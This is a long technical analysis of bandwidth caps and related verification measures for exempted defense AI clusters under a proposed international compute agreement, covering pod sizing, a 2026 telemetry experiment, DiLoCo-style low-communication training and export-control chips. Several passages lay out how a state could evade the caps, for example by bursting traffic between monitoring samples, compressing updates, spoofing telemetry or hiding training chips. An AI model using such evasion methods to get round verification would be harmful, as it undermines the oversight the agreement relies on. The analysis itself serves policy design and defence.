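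Some defense sites may already have suitable shielding. The SL5 draft takes its shielding requirements from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. But those rules are meant for owners who want the shielding to work, and here the owner may be trying to get a signal through. Inspectors would have to test the cages themselves and keep testing them.

Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat, because inspectors must stop an owner from communicating secretly with its own machines. They warn that signals could travel through power lines or heat. Heat would carry data much too slowly for training, but household adapters send network traffic through electrical wiring at well over a megabit per second, so each pod's power supply would need a filter.

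Inspectors enforcing a bandwidth cap can ignore the slowest channels, because joint training at a useful speed needs megabytes per second for months. But Cankaya and colleagues worry about very small leaks, since a few bits may be enough to reveal the result of a secret computation.

### How easily an owner could undo the cap

The switch that makes loading practical also makes breakout very easy, meaning that the owner openly leaves the agreement and removes its limits. The fast network is already in place, and the owner only has to turn it on. A ministry with 128 pods of H100s would then have the equivalent of Meta's cluster. It could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in less than two days and finish a training run as large as Llama's in 67 days.

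Cameras might show the switch moving, but other governments would have almost no time to respond. Inspectors could instead bring the fast cables for each loading and take them away afterwards. The ministry would then have to find or hide its own cables and switches before it could connect the pods.

Scher and Thiergart see advantages in a cap that is easy to change. The parties can tighten it as training methods improve or remove it if large training runs become safe, and an easy exit may make a government more willing to join. They also acknowledge the danger that a political change could end the arrangement, and cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example. A limit that had to last for decades would need to rely on something more permanent than network equipment.

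### What one pod can train by itself

The speed of the outside link does not limit training inside the pod. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 128 of them at 40% utilization perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year. At that rate, one pod would take about 24 years to complete a training run as large as Llama's.

The same pod would still pass the 10^24 limit in about seven and a half months. Its chips are also old. The current equivalent is the Rubin GPU, which Nvidia rates for training at 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with its 4-bit format.

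The table repeats the arithmetic for 128 chips at 40% utilization. Its last column gives the largest pod that would stay below 10^24 operations in a year.

| Chip and number format | Operations per year | Time to 10^24 | Time to Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Largest pod below 10^24 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.5 months | 24 years | 62 years | About 80 chips |
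| Rubin, 16-bit | 6.5 × 10^24 | 8 weeks | 6 years | 15 years | 19 chips |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^25 | 13 days | 16 months | 3.5 years | 4 chips |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5.7 × 10^25 | 6.5 days | 8 months | 21 months | 2 chips |

The 4-bit figures are probably optimistic because keeping such fast chips busy is difficult and some parts of training need more precise numbers. Even at 8 bits, one isolated pod could complete a training run as large as Llama's in 16 months.

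A single pod of 128 Rubins could perform 10^26 operations in 21 months to three and a half years without sending anything to another pod. That is uncomfortably close to the frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

An agreement should therefore define a pod by its total computing speed in the fastest number format usable for training. A limit of 128 chips would have let a pod's computing speed grow about ninefold between the H100 and the Rubin, if both used 8-bit numbers.

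The right pod size depends on what the agreement prohibits. If it allowed anything up to 10^26 operations, a ministry could have pods of more than 200 Rubins, or about three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks, and stay below the limit for a year. Under a limit of 10^24, one such rack would be far too powerful. The ministry would have to divide it into pods of two to four chips or buy a different product, such as the four-chip version Nvidia sells for scientific computing.

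Such small pods could still run some large models. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four of them could hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter. Larger models would need more compression or might not fit. The ministry would also lose the efficiency that led Scher and Thiergart to choose 128 chips.

Older chips might suit the exemption better, because they have more memory for the same amount of training power. With 8-bit numbers, 40 H100s could do about as much training in a year as four or five Rubins. The 40 H100s have 3,200 gigabytes of memory in total, while four Rubins have 1,152.

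## The 2026 test of bandwidth limits on working GPUs

The one-megabit cap came from calculations, but in July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements from a small working cluster. MIRI's Aaron Scher, who had helped propose both the cap and the draft agreement, supervised the project, so the people testing the idea hoped it would work.

### Two nodes and one cable

The cluster had two servers, or nodes, from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 gigabytes per second each way, connected the nodes and represented the link between two pods.

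Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained two language models across all four GPUs. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the model in the 2024 calculation. The other was a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each GPU stored a slice of the model and fetched the other slices when it needed them. This method sends more data than exchanging adjustments alone, so ordinary training performed somewhat worse in the test than it had to.

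The inference tests used Llama 2 70B for text, Stable Diffusion XL for images and Wan2.2 for five-second videos. Software on each node recorded network traffic every 15 seconds and sent the figures to a central database. An alarm went off if traffic exceeded one megabyte per second or two gigabytes in an hour.

Training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the nodes. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less. Video generation also stayed well below the alarm threshold, because each clip took a long time to compute and the transfers were far apart. Image generation came closest to the threshold, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second.

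Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of one megabyte per second, eight times the 2024 cap. That would stop ordinary training. One Llama run moved more than 10 terabytes. Transferring that much data takes about 83 minutes at two gigabytes per second and almost four months at one megabyte per second.

The margin for inference is smaller than it appears because the GPUs were lightly loaded. The text and image models each received one request every two seconds. Doubling the image requests might have pushed the peaks over the limit. Even at the measured peak rate, an hour of continuous image generation would move 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm.

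### The attempt to cheat with DiLoCo

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own alarm with DiLoCo, letting the two nodes share results only once every 500 batches. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the steady stream became occasional bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. The bursts were at least 150 times the alarm threshold, so the software detected them easily.

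Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the mechanism "withstands basic subversion attempts", but they showed only that an alarm went off. They did not slow the link to one megabyte per second during the DiLoCo run to see whether training could continue, and they do not report how long the run took.

By a rough estimate from their figures, 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to cross the link at one megabyte per second, or 14 hours if the total counts both directions. The ordinary run took 83 minutes, so the slowdown would be ten to twenty times, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

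A more careful cheat would also compress the updates. With the hundredfold compression that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, the whole run would send one gigabyte. Spread evenly over 83 minutes, that is 0.2 megabytes per second, which is below both alarm thresholds and would fit through the hard limit with almost no delay. The experiment did not test whether the model would still learn well with that much compression.

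An owner could also evade the alarm by sending data in short bursts between the 15-second samples, though the hourly total would still catch a full exchange for Llama 3.1 8B, which is 16 gigabytes without compression. A hard limit does not have this problem because it slows all data, whether or not anyone is measuring.

### Why the size of the cluster matters

A cheat that works on four GPUs might still fail on a real pod. At two bytes per parameter for each exchange and six operations per parameter for each token, the number of parameters cancels out. The bandwidth a pod needs for joint training, before any compression, is roughly

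*B* = *S* / 3*T*

where *B* is in bytes per second, *S* is the pod's speed in operations per second and *T* is the number of tokens it processes between exchanges. (A mixture-of-experts model needs more, because the adjustments cover all its parameters while each token uses only some of them.)

One of Meta's groups of 128 H100s was about 200 times as fast as two A100s running at 40% of their rated speed, so it would need about 200 times the bandwidth to exchange updates after the same number of tokens. The main question is how large *T* can get before the model performs worse. A brief run with an 8-billion-parameter model provides little evidence about that for a model a hundred times larger.

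The test was also too small to show how a cap would affect inference on a large model. Llama 2 70B fit on one node, so the cable carried little besides requests and answers. Production systems often spread a model over dozens of GPUs in many servers, and a cap between those servers would severely slow inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list several workloads they did not test, including weather simulation and the small experiments that take up much of a laboratory's computing. They also did not test LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and so exchanges much less data.

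Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer with 95% of its computing power under verification and 5% in secret data centers. The verified chips generate and score attempts at tasks, and the secret chips calculate the updates to the model. Training might then be about as efficient as before, although the developer would have to keep sending new versions of the model through the slow link. A fairly small number of hidden chips could therefore make a large, capped site with a defense exemption useful for training.

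### Faster inference needs a looser cap

The estimate of 1.4 megabytes (11.2 megabits) per second for DeepSeek-R1 exceeds both the hard limit in the same post and the 2024 cap. It is also slightly above the default range of 1 to 10 megabits per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. They would let owners negotiate a higher limit if the owners can show they need it. A defense ministry might find that awkward, because it would have to use its own secret workload as evidence.

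Newer hardware will need still more bandwidth. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs processed up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as servers that connect only eight. The next version of the rack, the GB300, reached up to 2.83 times the GB200's output on a larger DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth*. A gain of that size would raise the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 to about four megabytes per second.

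Raising the bandwidth cap would not necessarily weaken it. If training sped up as much as inference, a pod would also have to exchange its adjustments more often, so a cap raised in proportion would slow cheating just as much. But SemiAnalysis attributes the GB300's gain to its 50% larger memory, which lets engineers arrange inference more efficiently. Extra memory probably speeds up training less, so the gap between the bandwidth that training needs and the bandwidth that inference needs would narrow.

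Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends a cap of one gigabit per second for each rack, averaged over a minute, which is a thousand times the 2024 figure. The company, which develops verification technology for AI hardware, considers a 72-GPU rack running a model with about six trillion parameters, its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. The rack could read up to 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes each, that is 1.8 megabytes per second, or five to six with packaging. A workload with many images could need 30 to 60 megabytes per second.

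| Need or cap, for one pod | Megabytes per second each way |
|---|---|
| Cap proposed by Scher and Thiergart, 128 H100s | 0.125 |
| Hard limit proposed by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 |
| Text from DeepSeek-R1, 72 GPUs | 1.4 |
| Text into a six-trillion-parameter model, with packaging | 5–6 |
| Low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B, 128 H100s | 13.1 |
| Many images into a six-trillion-parameter model | 30–60 |
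| Cap proposed by Lucid Computing | 125 |

Lucid Computing can accept such a loose cap because it wants to stop only models about ten times larger than today's largest. Training one with 60 trillion parameters would require about 480 terabytes of memory. A rack has 13.5 terabytes on its GPUs, or 30.5 including the memory of its CPUs. Even using all of that memory, at least 16 racks would have to share each copy of the model and exchange data for every batch, so DiLoCo would not help.

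The design also includes a router that sends each incoming request to a random rack, so a rack that held one part of the model could not reliably pass its results to the rack that held the next part. Lucid Computing estimates that cheating would take at least 350 times as much computing time as normal training. That figure might fall to 25 if the owner could choose which racks sat behind which router, so auditors would have to control the assignment. An AI model produced these estimates, and no one had built or attacked the system when the company published the design.

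This cap would not suit an agreement with a low training threshold. It is almost ten times the bandwidth that low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B needs, and a single rack could easily hold a copy of that model. Lucid Computing excludes such models from its claims, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one rack. Intelligence agencies might also dislike random routing because they keep their most sensitive programs on separate machines.

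### Telemetry from inside the cluster

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm depends on telemetry, measurements the cluster sends out about itself. The inspector supplies the monitoring software. The owner installs it on every node and provides a live dashboard or regular reports.

A classified site would almost certainly refuse this monitoring, because it would have to run a foreign inspector's code on its most sensitive computers and keep a channel open for the results. The traffic figures would also reveal information, even without the content itself. Text, image and video generation produced visibly different traffic in the test, so a rival with the dashboard could make a good guess at what kind of material analysts were processing. A sudden increase at three in the morning might suggest that an operation was about to begin.

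The inspector would not gain much from the arrangement either. The owner controls the machines that run the software, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". The prototype also measured only the main network card and the PCIe connection, so an owner could move data through another card or the management network. A security chip that signed the reports would make them harder to fake, but the ministry would still be sending them to a rival. The prototype was a first step towards voluntary reporting within one country, where both problems are less serious.

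### A throttle at the edge

A throttle slows the link itself and does not have to report anything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth at the server tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's GPUs. They call the work a success but give no measurements.

Amodo Design's device is a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer with its own processor and memory that handles network traffic separately from the server's main processor. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes one model, Nvidia's BlueField-3, which has 16 processor cores and supports links of up to 400 gigabits per second. Because the limit runs on the DPU, it can be set up so that software on the main processor cannot change it.

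Inspectors could check that every outside cable goes through such a throttle, send test data through it as fast as possible, and measure how fast it comes out. Then they could seal the throttle and leave. The ministry would reveal the maximum speed of its link, which the agreement already specifies, but not how much of it the analysts use.

Other boundary devices would demand more of the ministry. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data center, and an auditor can later ask for the original data. Recording traffic this way is also harder than throttling it, which only requires counting data and delaying it. Amodo Design tested fingerprinting with the BlueField-3's built-in hardware and reached about 162 gigabits per second, well short of the 400 it wanted. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility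 of Secure Network Taps* lists further unresolved questions about tapping links inside a cluster, such as whether the optical signal would need amplification.

Nvidia already builds some of the needed equipment into its Vera Rubin racks. Each tray has a BlueField-4 with dedicated connections to the tray's network cards. According to the hardware site ServeTheHome, each tray needs about seven terabits per second of bandwidth, so a cap of one megabyte per second would leave roughly a millionth of that.

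Even with a cap on each tray, however, a GB200 rack still works as one pod of 72 GPUs. As SemiAnalysis describes, its 18 trays also share a second network, NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A throttle on the ordinary network does not slow NVLink. At one megabyte per second per tray, the rack's links to the outside would carry 18 megabytes per second in total, more than the 13 that low-communication training of DeepSeek-R1 might need. An agreement would therefore have to cap the whole rack and divide that limit among the trays. Inspectors would also have to check that no NVLink cable ran to another rack.

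A DPU is also more complex than a cable because it runs software, which the owner could try to change after the inspectors left. A test during a visit would not catch a limit that switches off later. The ministry would also worry that a device from abroad might copy its traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which the only parts both sides must trust are analog ones that they can inspect.

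Lucid Computing suggests putting two devices in series, one made by each side. This works well for a throttle because data can move no faster than the slower device allows, so the ministry would gain nothing by removing the limit from its own device. If the ministry encrypted the data before it reached the rival's device, the rival could copy only encrypted data. The rival could still measure how busy the link was, unless the ministry filled the unused capacity with random data.

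The other option is a link that is slow by design. Some industrial Ethernet equipment runs at 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second and has much less to tamper with than a small computer. That speed would be slightly too slow for the 72-GPU estimate without better compression. Raising the cap later would mean replacing the equipment at every pod, whereas a DPU needs only a new setting.

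## Training large models across small clusters with slow links

The two-node test did not show how rarely the chips in a large training run can communicate before the model's performance suffers. Better evidence now comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet in return for rewards, and from a simulator built at MIRI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the simulator to estimate the cost of training large models on many small, hidden clusters.

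### How low-communication training works

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All groups start with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of batches, called local steps.
3. Each group compares its new parameters with the old ones. The difference is its update.
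4. The groups average their updates, and a second algorithm applies the average to the shared model. This algorithm has momentum, so changes that recur from round to round build up.

With 100 local steps, the groups exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training, but the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares the drift to two hikers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them.

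The original method sends each update all at once, so the link is idle for most of the round and the chips then wait for the transfer. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while the chips keep training. This suits a capped link, which can then carry data all the time.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also lets the groups run at different speeds. A central program combines updates from whichever groups have sent them, giving more weight to groups that processed more data. Models of up to nine billion parameters scored about as well on benchmarks as those trained the ordinary way, and training a five-billion-parameter model needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run. In a simulation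 of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

This tolerance would help a ministry combine capped pods of different ages, and switching off one pod would not stop the run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the coordination further, requiring only that the copies stay close to one another.

Compression reduces the traffic further. In SparseLoCo, each group sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and rounds each to two bits. The group saves what it did not send and adds that to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

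### A model trained over the internet

The largest public test of these methods is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s (about 18 H100-equivalents). In each round, they trained for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

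Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 was trained on almost twice as much data, but it dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect. Still, Covenant-72B learned well despite very heavy compression.

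The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, according to Rahman. That is less than half the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and about 0.5% of 10^26.

The links were probably faster than the paper indicates. Lidin and colleagues report download speeds of 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of 110. Their compression figures imply that each group had to send about two gigabytes per round, which would take 145 seconds at that upload speed. Downloading the updates of up to 19 other groups would take ten minutes. Neither transfer fits into 70 seconds. The figures would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes instead of megabits.

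At one megabit per second, sending two gigabytes would take 4.4 hours. Each 20-minute round would take at least 13 times as long, even if a central server returned a combined update of the same size. If every group downloaded all the others' updates, as in the real run, it would take about 250 times as long.

### Rahman's simulation of small hidden nodes

Rahman imagines a developer trying to evade Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The developer keeps every node at or below this threshold and connects them over ordinary internet links of 100 megabits per second.

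The simulated run can last up to two years. Today that would make little sense, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Rahman puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months. If an agreement slowed progress, a two-year run could make sense.

The simulator estimates how many of the operations are as useful as they would be in an ordinary data center. For a layout in which every node holds a whole copy of the model, the formula is

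*C*′ = *C* × *a* × *b* × *c*

where *C* is the number of operations performed and *C*′ is the equivalent number in one data center. The other factors represent three kinds of loss:

- *a* is the loss from exchanging updates rarely. For a model with 250 billion parameters it is about 1 − 0.05 log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the number of local steps. With 50 local steps, training loses about 9% of its value.
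- *b* is the loss from compression. Rahman sets it at 0.99, mainly because of Covenant-72B.
- *c* is the loss from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is usually the largest loss.

A further adjustment accounts for model size. For any amount of compute, there is a most efficient balance between model size and the amount of training data. Small nodes have little memory, so the developer has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. Quality-adjusted compute is the amount of compute that would produce an equally good model in one data center at the most efficient balance.

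| Target (operations) | Nodes | Efficiency (*C*′/*C*) | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

Efficiency rises again in the last row because the simulator switches to a layout that splits each copy of the model between two nodes.

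The cheapest result is weak evidence about training over slow links. A single node of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in two years, almost reaching the 10^24 limit without communicating with any other node.

At the top end, the developer spends $3.8 billion and gets a model equivalent to one trained with about a fifth of the target compute. That is roughly GPT-4's estimated training compute, though today's algorithms would make much better use of it. The model has 180 billion parameters, so a run of this size would need more than 90 trillion tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B used about 16 trillion. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough data and admits that nobody has yet assembled so much from the open web. But developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run, so the adjustment is too harsh when the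 imbalance between model size and data is moderate.

All of these figures involve a lot of extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulated runs have 10 to 300 times as many parameters and up to 250 times as many copies. A single real run can also change the inputs considerably, as when Rahman raised the simulator's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant-72B.

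### What the simulation implies for a one-megabit cap

Rahman's links are a hundred times faster than the cap proposed by Scher and Thiergart, so the simulation does not refute that cap. The cost of reaching 10^25 operations rises steeply as the links slow down:

| Link speed | Hardware cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million |
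| 30 megabits per second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion |

Rahman gives no figure for one megabit per second. Extending the trend to capped pods would be a mistake because they could be much larger than 16 H100s. Larger pods can hold models of a more suitable size, and a training run needs fewer of them. Rahman also finds that costs rise more slowly when nodes can be larger.

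Rahman nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps. A developer hiding chips in ordinary buildings can buy a fast internet connection, and governments could hardly slow down everyone's broadband. A declared defense site avoids both problems because inspectors can throttle every cable. Rahman also argues that DiLoCo would remain workable at lower speeds with more compression and more local steps. That may be true, but by the simulator's estimates, cutting the speed from 100 to 10 megabits per second makes evasion about 90 times more expensive.

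### Memory limits and other countermeasures

The draft agreement already prohibited this kind of evasion. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the agreement's definition of a cluster included any chips networked to work together, wherever they were. The prohibition was hard to enforce because an inspector who found one small node might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

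MIRI has since added a memory threshold. A cluster would also need registration if its accelerators had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node could stay below the computing threshold and still hold a large model. The new rule would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality, and that reaching 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more. MIRI had said in an earlier announcement that the cost would nearly double.

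The finding about memory also applies to exempted pods, even though they would be registered. Older accelerators looked attractive for a ministry because they can hold a large model but have little training power. The same memory would make each pod more useful for secret joint training. An agreement that limited memory as well as speed would reduce that danger, but it would also exclude the largest models from permitted use.

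The other countermeasures are mostly ways of finding hidden chips. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice, along with ordinary intelligence work such as tracking large purchases. Monitoring internet traffic would help little, since each node needs less than 40 megabits per second and its traffic could be mistaken for a household's.

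These measures work less well against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, and gives the registry, the memory threshold and inspections a medium rating against states. Inspectors would have to visit suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing some of its nodes.

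### A new calculation for DeepSeek-R1

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had to assume that compression tested only in fine-tuning would also work when training a model from scratch. Covenant-72B largely confirms this assumption. Its compression figures can be combined with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimates for DeepSeek-R1, though neither paper does this.

Suppose several 72-GPU pods train a 671-billion-parameter model and each batch takes ten seconds. Suppose also that the updates compress as well as they did for Covenant-72B, that a central server returns a combined update of the same size, and that the chips keep training while the data moves.

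A full update at 16 bits per parameter is 1.342 terabytes. The method used by Lidin and colleagues compresses this about 73-fold, to about 18 gigabytes. For every 4,096 parameters, it sends 64 values of 14 bits each, two for the change and 12 for its position, for a total of 896 bits. Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146-fold because they compare the compressed update with 32-bit numbers.

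The table compares two caps on link speed. The looser cap, 1.4 megabytes per second, is just fast enough for the estimated inference traffic of such a pod. The stricter cap, from the 2024 proposal, is one megabit (0.125 megabytes) per second.

| Local steps between exchanges | Bandwidth needed each way | Slowdown at 1.4 MB/s | Slowdown at 0.125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, as for Covenant-72B | 61 MB/s | 44 times | 490 times |
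| 100 | 18 MB/s | 13 times | 150 times |
| 500 | 3.7 MB/s | 2.6 times | 29 times |

With 500 local steps, the gap between joint training and inference has almost closed. A government willing to cheat might well accept training that took two or three times as long. The one-megabit cap would still be a serious obstacle, since a single exchange would take about 41 hours.

Nobody has shown that a model this large would learn well with 500 local steps and 73-fold compression. Lidin and colleagues used 30 steps and warn that exchanging only every 100 steps makes the model worse. The simulator's formula for a 250-billion-parameter model gives a more optimistic estimate. If it holds, moving from 50 to 500 local steps raises the loss from rare exchanges only from 9% to about 14%.

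### Separate limits for each direction

Scher and Thiergart suggest different limits for incoming and outgoing data. In their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a pod reads text five times as fast as it writes it, so a tight limit on outgoing data would hinder joint training more than it would hinder reading.

If the same five-to-one ratio applied to DeepSeek-R1, the pod would need 1.4 megabytes per second in and about 0.28 out. The outgoing limit would restore part of the gap by slowing joint training 13-fold with 500 local steps and about 65-fold with 100.

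The benefit depends on what the ministry does with its models. Analysts who feed in thousands of intercepted messages and get back short summaries need very little outgoing bandwidth. If the pod wrote one token for every hundred it read, the outgoing limit could be about 14 kilobytes per second, and even training with 500 local steps would be roughly 250 times slower. But a model that writes software or reasons at length before answering may produce more text than it reads, in which case the ministry would need a looser limit.

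Limits on incoming data may also be more effective than the table suggests. Each pod picks its own 64 changes from every 4,096, so the combined update from many pods contains many more than 64. The server would have to compress the update again, with some loss of accuracy, or send each pod more data than that pod sent.

Compressing the text itself would help most. Scher and Thiergart estimate that text can be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would make the one-megabit cap practical again. Their estimate may be optimistic for intercepted messages, which are less predictable than a model's own writing. At three bits per token, the pod would need 270 kilobytes per second, and joint training with 500 local steps would be about 14 times slower.

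### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The calculations above concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can greatly improve the model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning. A bandwidth cap would create the same incentive.

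Suppose one of a ministry's pods does the training while the others generate attempts at tasks. The attempts fit through the link easily, but the new parameters are harder to move. At one megabit per second, the training pod would need 41 hours to send an 18-gigabyte update, and the other pods would meanwhile work with an old version. At 1.4 megabytes per second, it would need less than four hours. A strict outgoing limit would help constrain this kind of training, because every update has to leave the training pod.

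This arrangement also weakens a limit on pod size. A set of 80 H100s takes about a year to perform 10^24 operations. If generating attempts took nine-tenths of the computing, one such set could do the training part of a 10^25-operation run while nine similar sets generated the attempts.

A single pod could also fine-tune a finished model without using links to other pods. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a lower cap for fine-tuning, 10^23 operations, which 80 H100s would reach in about five weeks. A pod that stayed below this cap for a year could have only eight H100s, and their 640 gigabytes of memory could not hold Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1 at 16 bits per parameter. A pod large enough to run these models at that precision could therefore also exceed the fine-tuning cap within a year, regardless of its link speed.

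Synthetic data is even easier to move, because the other pods never need to receive a new model. A link of one megabit per second can carry about 1.9 trillion tokens a year. In that time, a pod of 128 H100s could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on only about 0.7 trillion tokens, so the pod's computing speed would limit training before the link did.

### Better algorithms make every pod more powerful

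Algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for a given capability, so a pod becomes more dangerous even if nobody modifies it. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold. Rahman assumes an agreement would slow the gain to 50% a year, a figure based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues.

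A simple way to compare these rates is to ask when one H100 could train, in a year, a model as capable as 80 H100s can train in a year today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until one H100 matches 80 |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.4 years |
| 60-fold | 13 months |

At that point, no limit on cluster size or bandwidth could prevent the training that the original agreement was meant to stop. *The Closing Window* describes a similar end point, where a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

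Small pods may not benefit this quickly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the recent progress is like this, the usual estimates overstate how fast a capped pod would improve.

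But those algorithms come from laboratories that expected to keep building larger clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit on computing might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs. An exempted defense site would be a good place to do that research, because its pods could run thousands of small experiments and inspectors would not be allowed to see what they were.

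## Nvidia's bandwidth-limited export chips and DeepSeek-V3

The only large deployment of a bandwidth cap on AI chips resulted from export controls. For about a year from late 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese companies accelerators with deliberately slowed links because a US rule restricted the faster versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest openly available models of 2024, on 2,048 of these accelerators and published detailed accounts of how it did so.

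### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia made for it

The US Commerce Department set out the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license for export to China if it reached both of two thresholds:

- **Performance of 4,800.** This figure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches it exactly.
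- **A transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.** This counts traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections, except those to its working memory.

The export controls just barely covered Nvidia's A100. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 16 gives a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections to neighboring chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 has a score of about 15,800 and 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth.

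The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either number, and it lowered the link bandwidth. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same NVLink bandwidth for the H800, a modified H100. The PCIe connection added about 128, which still left the H800 below the 600 threshold. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training AI. At 16 and 8 bits, the H800 was as fast as an H100.

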